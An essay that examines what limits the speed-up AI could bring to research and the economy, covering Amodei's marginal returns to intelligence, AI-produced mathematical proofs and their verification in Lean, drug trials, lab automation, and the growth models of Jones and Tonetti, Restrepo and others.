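*Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay in which Amodei imagined his "country of geniuses", is mostly about what such a country could and couldn't speed up. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

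He lists five things that can keep the return low:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would have the same problem.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
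- People set limits through laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone.
- The laws of physics set limits too, such as the minimum energy it takes to erase a bit of information.

Amodei treats only the last of these as absolute. He thinks that, given a few years, AI will find ways around many of the others. It could invent cell-based tests to replace those on live animals, speed up construction of the accelerator, or help reform the clinical trial system. He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily in its early years and less over time.

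He forecasts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that it is usually a tool, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more talent would produce such tools ten times as often, for several reasons. The same few people make many of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier, since biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use for editing genes. The projects often succeeded with little money. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He doubts that AI could make the same progress in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

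Some of this evidence has other explanations. The same people may keep making discoveries because early success brings them money, students and good equipment. The delay before CRISPR is obvious in hindsight, but nobody has counted the leads from the 1980s that looked just as promising and came to nothing. A new tool also takes a long time to reach patients. The first medicine based on CRISPR won approval in late 2023, eleven years after scientists showed that the system could cut DNA at a chosen place.

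### Research tasks that AI cannot speed up

Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, turned Amodei's phrase into a model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the model, a research project consists of many tasks, from framing a question to running a centrifuge. The tasks are complements, and people can do all of them while machines can do some. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to get the fastest progress.

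If AI does its tasks perfectly and at almost no cost, Jones's results reduce to one formula:

largest speed-up = u^(−1/(1 − e))

Here *u* is the share of research spending that now goes on tasks AI doesn't improve, and *e* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When an unlimited input accounts for a third of costs and *e* is 0.5, the formula for the whole economy gives a gain of 1.5 times. Jones's formula gives 2.25 times, because a single laboratory can also take the third of its budget that it used to spend on that input and buy 50% more of everything else, which multiplies the gain by another 1.5. If every laboratory did this, microscopes and technicians would become more expensive and the gain would be smaller.

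| Share of spending AI doesn't improve | Largest speed-up at *e* = 0.5 | At *e* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sixths | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Two thirds | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 4 times | 8 times |
| One third | 9 times | 27 times |
| One tenth | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The first two rows are Jones's own examples at *e* = 0.5. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures. If everything else laboratories pay for became infinitely productive and people's tasks stayed the same, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those other inputs, because the rest are buildings, materials and telescopes, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

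Large gains come from AI taking over the work that people do now. Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, which is Amodei's forecast for biology. At *e* = 0.5, AI would have to take over about half of people's research tasks to reach that speed, however good it was at them. That estimate assumes that equipment also improves without limit. If AI did all of the human work in a laboratory, including the work at the bench, but the third of the budget spent on equipment and materials bought no more than before, progress would be at most nine times as fast.

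Amodei and Jones disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people and robots, and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data. Jones agrees that AI with such a broad role could speed up research enormously, but he doubts that much of the work in experimental fields can be done on a computer.

The elasticity matters just as much. Jones cites a study he co-wrote that estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found complements in all of them, with an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field. But that study compared teams with different people, and people may combine with each other differently than they do with machines. Growiec and colleagues' estimate for researchers and equipment was higher, 0.7 to 0.8. If a third of spending is out of AI's reach, raising the elasticity from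 0.5 to that range would raise the ceiling from 9 times to between 39 and 243 times.

Jones also suggests checking whether progress exploded when machines became vastly better at an important research task. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. He makes the same point about telescopes, and about AlphaFold within drug design as a whole. In chip design, Oettl (2026) notes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, AI now lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but the earlier design stages and the tests of manufacturing and reliability still set the pace. These examples are good evidence that tasks are complements, but because machines took over only one stage in each, they are poor evidence about what happens when machines take over most of the stages at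 once.

Jones's model measures progress per dollar, so in the model a laboratory can always buy more of whatever is scarce. But money cannot shorten a five-year follow-up, so the model is probably too optimistic about fields where research is mostly waiting.

### Mathematics

Jones names pure mathematics as a field where nearly all the work is thinking. In his model, *u* would be close to zero, and cheap thinking should cause an explosion of results. Something like this began in autumn 2026.

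On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that OpenAI considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard some problems are for computers, and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

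OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had broken an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. The company also corrected 14 more, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, without which nobody can work out its success rate.

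Human readers have been slow to get through the manuscripts. If an expert needs two weeks to read one properly, reading all 722 would take about 28 years of work, while the model's thinking on 372 results, at three hours each, comes to less than seven weeks. A hundred experts could share the reading and finish in about 14 weeks, but few problems have a hundred experts, and even experts can't follow some of the papers. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He couldn't follow it, and told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

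Computers can take over much of the checking. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that checking it could take weeks. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it in a day, using several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When a proof is written in Lean, mathematicians no longer have to wait for people to read it before they know the result is true.

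Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's library already contained a standard version. It has been harder for other problems. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluids always behave well, and another 17 hours to write the solution in Lean and check it, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's.

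OpenAI's 1,147-page work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, is disputed. The physicists who vetted it mainly compared the Lean code with the claims in words, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department. According to the post, one of the constructions, which OpenAI linked to the Standard Model of particle physics, lacks the model's essential features. If that is right, flawless code would not have helped, because checking code does not show whether a theorem describes the physics.

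People also read proofs to understand them. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was thrilled by the proof but said that no human fully understands it yet. Whether this slows mathematics down depends on how mathematicians use a result. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI's proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim some technical difficulties in his own work, although he doubts that anyone understands it. So a mathematician can build on a theorem without understanding its proof. But Kim already had to know what the theorem was for, and mathematicians usually find new methods by seeing why an old proof works.

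AI could do that kind of reading too. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis by adapting an idea from 1969, and Claude developed it beyond what he could follow. A later model might learn from the argument and use it elsewhere without any person understanding it. Mathematics would then advance as fast as the machines could work, and human reading would limit only what people know about it. According to Infobae, some mathematicians who spoke to Scientific American suspect that OpenAI's model generated some of its own questions, because those questions are so specific or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked.

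### Drug development

A new drug has to pass tests in people, usually in three phases. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 mainly tests safety in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients and takes several months to two years. Phase 3 tests it in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. The table uses typical values from these ranges for the trials. For the other stages, it uses rough assumptions, including that half of the laboratory work before the trials is thinking.

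| Stage | Years now | Years if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound and testing it in cells and animals | 4 | 2 |
| Phase 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Phase 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Planning and analysis between stages | 1 | 0 |
| Review by the regulator | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 7 |

If thinking were instant, a drug would reach patients about 1.6 times as fast. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that regulators would let AI do all their reading and judging. The trials alone take five years, and analysis can't make a patient's disease progress any sooner.

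Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because the drugs barely work. Weaker drugs need larger trials. If a drug raises the share of patients who recover from 50 to 55 per cent, a standard trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to tell the effect from chance. If the drug raises it to 90 per cent, about 20 in each group are enough. Small trials recruit quickly, and regulators have faster routes for drugs with large effects. Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He thinks better science would produce better drugs, each taking about a year from start to finish.

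Two things weaken the reply. Small trials miss rare harms, because a company needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. A stronger drug also doesn't shorten a trial when the outcome takes years to appear. The Covid trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the virus, but a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to last long enough for untreated people to develop it. Amodei accepts this for ageing, saying that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years without being able to know that they had.

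Researchers could run a trial of an ageing drug in months if they had a biomarker they trusted. A biomarker is a measurement, such as the level of a blood protein, that changes early and reliably predicts the later outcome. Showing that a marker predicts the outcome takes long-term data. Some of those data already exist in old studies, and AI might find markers that people have missed. But a marker that predicts disease in untreated people may not predict it in patients taking a drug that changes the marker directly, so companies would probably still have to follow some patients for years.

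AI could increase the number of new drugs more than it speeds up each one. The FDA estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of the drugs that reach phase 3 get through it. With the durations in the table, companies run about 35 years of trials for every drug that gets through all three phases. If AI could pick only the drugs that work, each success would need 5 years of trials, so companies could get seven times as many drugs through trials with the same hospitals and patients, though each drug would still take about seven years.

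Amodei's forecast depends on this difference. He expects many lines of research to run in parallel, with "a few tries" one after another in each. At a year per try, three tries fit into his 5 to 10 years. At seven years per try, they take 21, and medicine would get many drugs based on what biologists know when AI arrives but few based on results from the first round of trials. His forecast for basic biology is much easier to defend because experiments there take days or months and it doesn't rely on trials in the same way.

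### Hands and robots

Laboratory work is physical, unlike mathematics, but involves shorter waits than medicine. Good advice may not help someone who can't carry it out. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of those who had help from mid-2025 AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core laboratory task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who didn't. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five.

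The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI doubled or halved a novice's chances. Still, it is evidence against the idea that expert-level answers quickly turn a beginner into a capable experimenter. The models were more than a year behind those of late 2026, though, and an experienced technician who already has the manual skill might gain much more from being told what to try next.

Robots can do laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 chose the tests and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by about 40 per cent. The robots tested an average of about 6,000 mixtures per round, but the model could use the results to change its approach only five times.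 The task also suited AI agents because it had a score to improve.

Researchers can sometimes shorten the rounds too. Chemists at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that their automated laboratory collected at least ten times as much data when it measured reactions continuously instead of waiting for each one to settle. The reactions ran no faster, but the scientists wasted less of the time they took, which is a small example of what Amodei means by intelligence routing around a limit. This saves the most time where a laboratory had been idle between measurements. In a year-long mouse study, continuous measurement might reveal a trend sooner, but the mice would age at the same speed.

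Somebody also has to build the robots and supply them with reagents. Under Jones's formula at *e* = 0.5, cheap thinking alone can make a laboratory at most 4 times as fast if it spends half its budget on technicians, equipment and materials. If technicians accounted for a third of the budget and robots did their work at almost no cost, *u* would fall to a sixth and the ceiling would rise to 36 times. Most of the potential gain in the laboratory therefore depends on machines that can handle tubes and animals as well as AI handles text.

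### More papers and more progress

A study in *Nature* of 41 million papers found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as much as those who don't. It also found that AI use narrows the range of topics science covers by nearly 5 per cent.

The threefold difference doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. Productive scientists with large groups and good data may adopt new tools sooner, and researchers comparing people can adjust only for the differences they can measure. Paper counts are also an imprecise measure of progress. OpenAI's October release contained nearly two manuscripts for each problem it addressed, so counting papers would make it look almost twice as productive as counting results would.

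Even if AI tripled the number of papers, Jones's model suggests that discoveries could rise by much less. AI speeds up analysis and writing, but the experiments that supply the data may go no faster. Scientists can then publish more by dividing the same data into smaller papers or by reanalysing public data. If scientists read no more than before, three times as many papers means that each gets, on average, a third of the attention, and an important result is easier to miss.

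Topics have probably narrowed because AI works well in fields that already have large collections of data. Choosing such a topic makes sense for a scientist who wants results, but when many do the same, more of them look for the same discoveries. A defender of AI could say that a loss of 5 per cent is small compared with so much extra work, and that scientists may be right to leave topics where nothing was happening. Nobody can judge that until it becomes clear which neglected topics mattered. CRISPR, Amodei's best example of a discovery that cleverer people could have made earlier, began as an oddity in the DNA of bacteria. A machine that could connect everything biologists know would have spotted its use sooner, but only if somebody had chosen to study those bacteria.

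## What limits the economy when thinking is cheap

A discovery makes people richer only when somebody builds or sells something based on it, and most of that work happens outside laboratories. Two economic models reach very different conclusions about how cheap thinking would affect the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to speed up gradually, because people will keep doing some essential tasks for decades. Restrepo studies an economy in which computers can do all the work, and finds that output grows as fast as the supply of compute.

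### An economy of weak links

Like Korinek and Suh, Jones and Tonetti divide production into many tasks. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but different tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. A firm gives a task to machines once they can do it more cheaply than people.

The switch itself saves nothing. Suppose a clerk costs $100 a day and a machine that does the same work falls in price from $130 a day to $100. On the day the firm switches, its costs stay the same. But if the cost of the machine keeps falling by 4 per cent a year, the task costs about $66 a day ten years later, while a clerk would probably cost about as much as before. Automation pays because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in one equation:

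productivity growth = people's improvement and other sources + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate people's improvement and other sources at −0.1 per cent a year, capital's share at 0.35 and the machines' lead at 3.6 percentage points a year. Together these give the actual productivity growth of about 1.2 per cent. The official figures already exclude gains from education, which helps explain why people's improvement looks so small. Jones and Tonetti also think that a graduate without a computer is probably only slightly better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay today than in 1950.

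They then calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950. They estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. If the share had stayed at a third while machines kept improving, the machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero. Further improvements to machines would then have made hardly any difference, and productivity growth would have been at least 87 per cent lower.

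That figure changes with the elasticity. It is 57 per cent at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 per cent at 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The results depend even more on an AI research tool's estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over. If automation went half as fast as the tool estimated, the machines' minimum lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation drove growth. The numbers have also changed between drafts. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version, the lead was at least 5 points, and stopping automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all productivity growth.

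A weak-link economy gains little when one task improves, but it can lose a lot when one fails. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would add only 2 per cent to output, but losing 90 per cent of today's software would cut output by about 15 per cent. Charles Jones concludes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and make its dangers arrive sooner, for example if someone uses a system with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system.

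### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti extend the model to predict growth. A fixed share of output pays for research that improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and so pays for more research. They assume ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated (φ = −2), and run the model with two speeds of machine improvement.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
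|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite just before 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry means that something outside the model, such as land or energy, would stop growth first. Even in the fast simulation, the explosion comes only after about 40 years, and only if machines take over the last tasks that people do.

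If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at those tasks. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks and the other 5 per cent stayed as they are, output would rise only about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3.

In the slow simulation, the economy looks almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. An economist in 2060 would see slightly faster growth in either case, and couldn't tell from it whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation.

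Jones and Tonetti also give a condition for explosive growth in the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, growth explodes if the result is above 1:

(people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − *e*)) / growth of the economy

The automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. In the slow simulation, with 0.5 for people's improvement, 1.7 for the automation rate and 3 for growth, the result is about 0.98, just below the threshold of 1. An automation rate of 1.8 would put it above the threshold, and the AI tool's estimates can't be that precise. At the computer industry's automation rate of about 4, the result is about 2.1. Which side of the threshold the slow simulation falls on matters less this century, because growth changes very slowly when the result is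 near 1.

Newer figures are higher for the fast case and almost unchanged for the slow one. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones calls the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and marks growth rates of 4.7, 7.3 and 13 per cent along its curve, compared with 4.2, 6.1 and 9.6 per cent in the March paper.

### An economy that runs on compute

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can replace an hour of human work in any task, and that compute grows without limit while the number of people does not. He concludes that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work, meaning work that the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. For example, if only people repaired power stations, repairs would hold back everything else as data centres multiplied, and an extra hour of repair work would become more and more valuable. At some point it would be worth using compute for repairs, however much compute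 that required.

In a small example, an economy has ten workers and makes one kind of product, and each item takes an hour of design and an hour of building. Machines need 1 unit of compute to replace an hour of design and 9 to replace an hour of building, so a product made entirely by machines takes 10 units. People who can do either job are most useful as builders, because each hour they build saves 9 units. The table gives the results for one hour.

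| Units of compute | Products | Wage, in products | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 109 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,009 | 0.9 | 0.009% |

Restrepo calls output "linear" in compute and labour because an extra unit of either adds a fixed amount, however much there is of the other. In this example, a unit of compute adds a tenth of a product and a worker adds nine tenths. If there were no AI, an hour of design would be useless without an hour of building.

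As in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, a worker earns only the value of the compute that could replace them, which here is 9 units, or 0.9 products. Output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero even though nobody's wage falls. Compute becomes the limiting input, because with a million units, 1 per cent more compute raises output by almost exactly 1 per cent. For physical work, Restrepo's "compute" includes the energy machines need as well as their calculations.

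Workers in the example earn more than before AGI. Restrepo proves that this holds for total wages in his model, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. Individual workers can still earn less. If all ten workers earned 0.5 before AGI, but five could only design and the other five could only build, designers would now earn 0.1 each and builders 0.9, leaving total wages unchanged at 5. Restrepo adds that the proof can fail if other resources, such as land, are scarce, because workers in the separate zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

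Labour's share might take some time to fall. Restrepo values all human work in compute, at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second per brain, or 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^27 for eight billion people. The world's AI chips could do about 10^22 operations a second in 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025). If the chip stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would match the compute of all human brains in 6 to 11 years, and labour's share would then be at most half. If AI can do a person's work with much less compute than a brain uses, as Epoch's figures for software work suggest, labour's share would fall sooner.

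How people experience the transition depends on whether compute or good algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, firms already know how to automate a task but wait until it is worth the compute, and wages change gradually. If good algorithms are scarce, a breakthrough can automate a task overnight. People who were the only ones able to do an essential job, and who may have been very well paid for it, then lose that premium at once.

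Some work that isn't a bottleneck, which Restrepo calls supplementary work, may stay with people for good. Customer support is one example. People would keep such a job if enough of them did it for less than the compute would cost, so it would not pay well. Restrepo doubts that a preference for human contact protects many jobs. He asks whether patients would still insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist were always available and as good as the best people in the world.

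Research raises the growth rate further. If compute also does all scientific work, Restrepo finds:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

β is 1 − φ, so the faster ideas get harder to find, the larger β is. If compute grows by 15 per cent a year, output grows by 20 per cent a year when φ is −2 and by 30 per cent when φ is 0. Wages also rise in this version, because a person's work saves compute and better technology makes each unit of compute more valuable. When φ is −2, wages would grow by 5 per cent a year, far faster than they do now but far slower than output.

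### Whether machines can do every essential task

The two models agree more than their conclusions suggest. If machines take over every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, production depends on machines alone and growth explodes. If machines can't do one bottleneck task in Restrepo's model, people limit growth again. The outcome depends mainly on whether such a task exists and how easily the economy can substitute other tasks for it.

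| | Long-run growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every essential task | At least as fast as compute | Falls to zero |
| Some tasks always need people, elasticity of 1 | Faster when compute grows faster, but only in part | Stays constant |
| Some tasks always need people, elasticity of 0.3 | As fast as people improve | Rises to 100% |

The middle row is Bara's objection to Restrepo. It rests on Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard for machines, while mathematics is comparatively easy for them. Bara cites estimates that reasoning takes a language model 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second, and that controlling a robot's hands takes 10^15 to 10^18. Jones and Tonetti use the same paradox to justify the assumption in their accounting that firms first automate the tasks where people are least productive.

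Bara shows that if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, workers keep a fixed share of income for ever, which could be half, for example. But if every physical task is possible but expensive to automate, labour's share falls to zero as compute grows, and the paradox only delays the fall. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92.

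Those dates depend on a unit error. Bara puts the world's AI compute at about 10^22 operations a second, but in the example uses that number as the total for a year, which makes the total about 30 million times too low. The example also has a workforce of only 500,000 people. With the correct unit and 3.5 billion workers, compute growing 22 per cent a year, as Bara assumes, would be enough to replace all physical work after about 50 years. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would take less than nine years.

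Besides computation, a robot doing a physical job needs hands that don't break and batteries that last a shift, and it has to be safe around people. The purchase price may be a smaller obstacle. A robot that cost $60,000 and worked 6,000 hours a year for five years would cost $2 an hour, plus power and repairs, so firms in most rich countries would buy it if it did the job reliably.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include rewiring an old building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sport. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency's 2005 driverless car race.

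Restrepo could accept all of these examples and still reach his conclusion. Professional sport is probably supplementary by his definition, because nobody needs more of it to build power stations. Electrical work is much more likely to be a bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so even sport can end up holding back growth. If factories made everything except care and live entertainment almost free, people might spend most of their income on those services, and measured growth would slow because they hardly improve. But people would still have far more goods, medicine and energy than now.

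In the 2026 draft *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Cunningham replies that weak links describe the world before AGI. He defines AGI as able to do everything any person can do, including physical work through robots, so if a task still needs a person, AGI hasn't arrived. He reads Jones and Tonetti's modest forecasts as a prediction that AGI won't arrive for decades, and he wants to know why they are confident of that.

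Cunningham treats AGI as extra workers. He starts with 100 million of them, roughly the number of H100-equivalent chips he expects in 2030, and doubles the number every year. If labour's share is two thirds and the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is 1, doubling the workforce raises output by about 59 per cent before firms add machines. The draft gives a third, which would be right if labour's share were about 0.4. Once firms have invested in enough machines for the new workers, output roughly doubles each year too.

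Cunningham also answers the objection that firms take decades to adopt new technology. Suppose they close only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and possible output each year, a rate at which halving a fixed gap would take 20 years. If possible output doubles every year, it is 32 times as high after five years, and actual output has nearly tripled. Slow adoption therefore can't hold growth down for long, provided that possible output keeps doubling every year. He accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth.

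His argument works for his own definition of AGI but not for the narrower one, which covers only cognitive tasks. Even a small gap in AI's abilities could limit growth. Cunningham is puzzled by a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts expected growth between 2025 and 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In a weak-link economy, growth could still be modest if AI can do most tasks but not all of them, though by 2050 AI would have had another 20 years to learn the rest.

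### How quickly the weak links could go

If the last tasks decide the outcome, the most useful criticisms of Jones and Tonetti concern how soon machines will be able to do those tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that their model contains nothing specific to AI. It was written in March about the January figures, which projected output only 4 per cent above trend in 2040, but most of its points also apply to the later version.

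Inventors respond to incentives, but in the model, research improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, however valuable a task has become. If only a shortage of electricians were delaying an enormous boom, companies would spend heavily on robots that could wire buildings. Jones and Tonetti's estimates include some of this effect, because inventors also had reasons to target expensive work in the past. But the incentive would be much stronger if a handful of tasks were holding back an economy several times as rich as today's.

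The model also has no digital workers. The essay suggests adding AI labour to each task alongside people and machines, with its own stock that grows through investment. This probably wouldn't change the model much by itself because, as Jones and Tonetti note, adding a new way of doing a task has the same effect as raising the productivity of the existing machines. Digital workers would matter more if they could learn new tasks on their own, because firms would no longer have to develop a machine for each one. The automation rate could then jump well above 2 per cent a year.

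We can't tell from past data whether that will happen. Jones and Tonetti's figures end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they include almost no effect of AI that can do many kinds of work. Someone could accept their whole model, expect capable general-purpose robots around 2030, and predict explosive growth soon after. The elasticity would then matter much less, because it measures how far people's tasks hold back output, and people would have few essential tasks left. The case for a long delay is that automation has continued at a fairly steady rate since 1950, even as computers, industrial robots and the internet arrived. Those were also general technologies to some extent, but none could learn a new job from instructions.

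The essay also questions the assumption that each task is done entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. If AI glasses let an electrician wire a house in half the time, people get better at the tasks that hold back growth. That would raise the minimum rate of long-run growth if some tasks always need people. If tools helped people improve at those tasks by 2 per cent a year instead of 0.5, long-run growth would be 2 per cent, about the same as now.

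Finally, AI might change how research works by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries (a higher φ) or avoid duplicating one another's work (a higher λ). The essay's evidence for this is anecdotal so far. It also concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

### When output buys more compute

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so in his model AGI doesn't by itself cause explosive growth. But a richer economy has more money to spend on chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study this feedback, and Jones and Tonetti list them among the economists who think that automating the production of both goods and ideas could make growth explosive.

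Jones and Tonetti's model includes such a loop for all machines. Suppose better technology raises output by 1 per cent. Firms invest part of the extra income, and eventually have 1 per cent more machines. If capital's share of income is *s*, those machines raise output by another *s* per cent, which pays for still more machines. The total is:

1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *s*)

When capital's share of income is 0.36, a 1 per cent improvement in productivity eventually raises output by about 1.6 per cent, because some of the extra output is invested in more capital, which raises output again. With a share of 0.9, output would rise by 10 per cent, and the gain grows without limit as the share approaches 1. This loop is fairly weak today because machines need people to work with them, but it gets stronger as automation lowers labour's share.

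In Restrepo's economy, where labour's share is close to zero, the loop can keep growth going by itself:

growth of compute = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of equipment − share that wears out

Compute grows by 20 per cent a year if each dollar of chips, buildings and power supply produces 80 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests half of that output, and a fifth of the equipment wears out each year. It would keep growing at that rate with no new ideas. If research raises annual output per dollar of equipment to $1, growth rises to 30 per cent, and at $1.60 it is 60 per cent.

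Growth then speeds up without limit, because more compute also means more research. If we add this loop to Restrepo's equations, leave out wear and keep the shares for investment and research fixed, the time until output becomes infinite is (β + 1) divided by the growth rate of compute. With a φ of −2, which makes β equal to 3, and compute growth of 20 per cent a year, that is 20 years. Restrepo says that an explosion would require an exploding amount of compute, which the economy would produce in this version.

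Real economies would run into other limits before that. If chip factories take years to build, extra spending mostly raises the price of chips for a while. Natural resources are a more lasting limit, even though their share of income is under 5 per cent. By the formula for an unlimited input, if everything except natural resources became unlimited, output would rise only 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, about 20-fold at 0.5 and about 1,100-fold at 0.7. A 20-fold rise would take about 150 years at 2 per cent growth, so even a fairly tight resource limit leaves room for a boom much larger than any in history.

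### Measured effects so far

Forecasts for the next ten years are far lower. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the decade. In a reply the same year, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points.

Forecasts like these usually multiply the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the average saving. If AI saves 15 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of costs, productivity rises by a total of 0.75 per cent, or less than 0.1 points a year over ten years. If it saves 25 per cent on tasks that make up 28 per cent of costs, productivity rises by 7 per cent, or about 0.7 points a year. Much of the disagreement can therefore come from how many tasks AI will help with by a given date. Neither forecast is very informative about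 AGI, since both are limited to what AI can do within a decade and leave most tasks to people.

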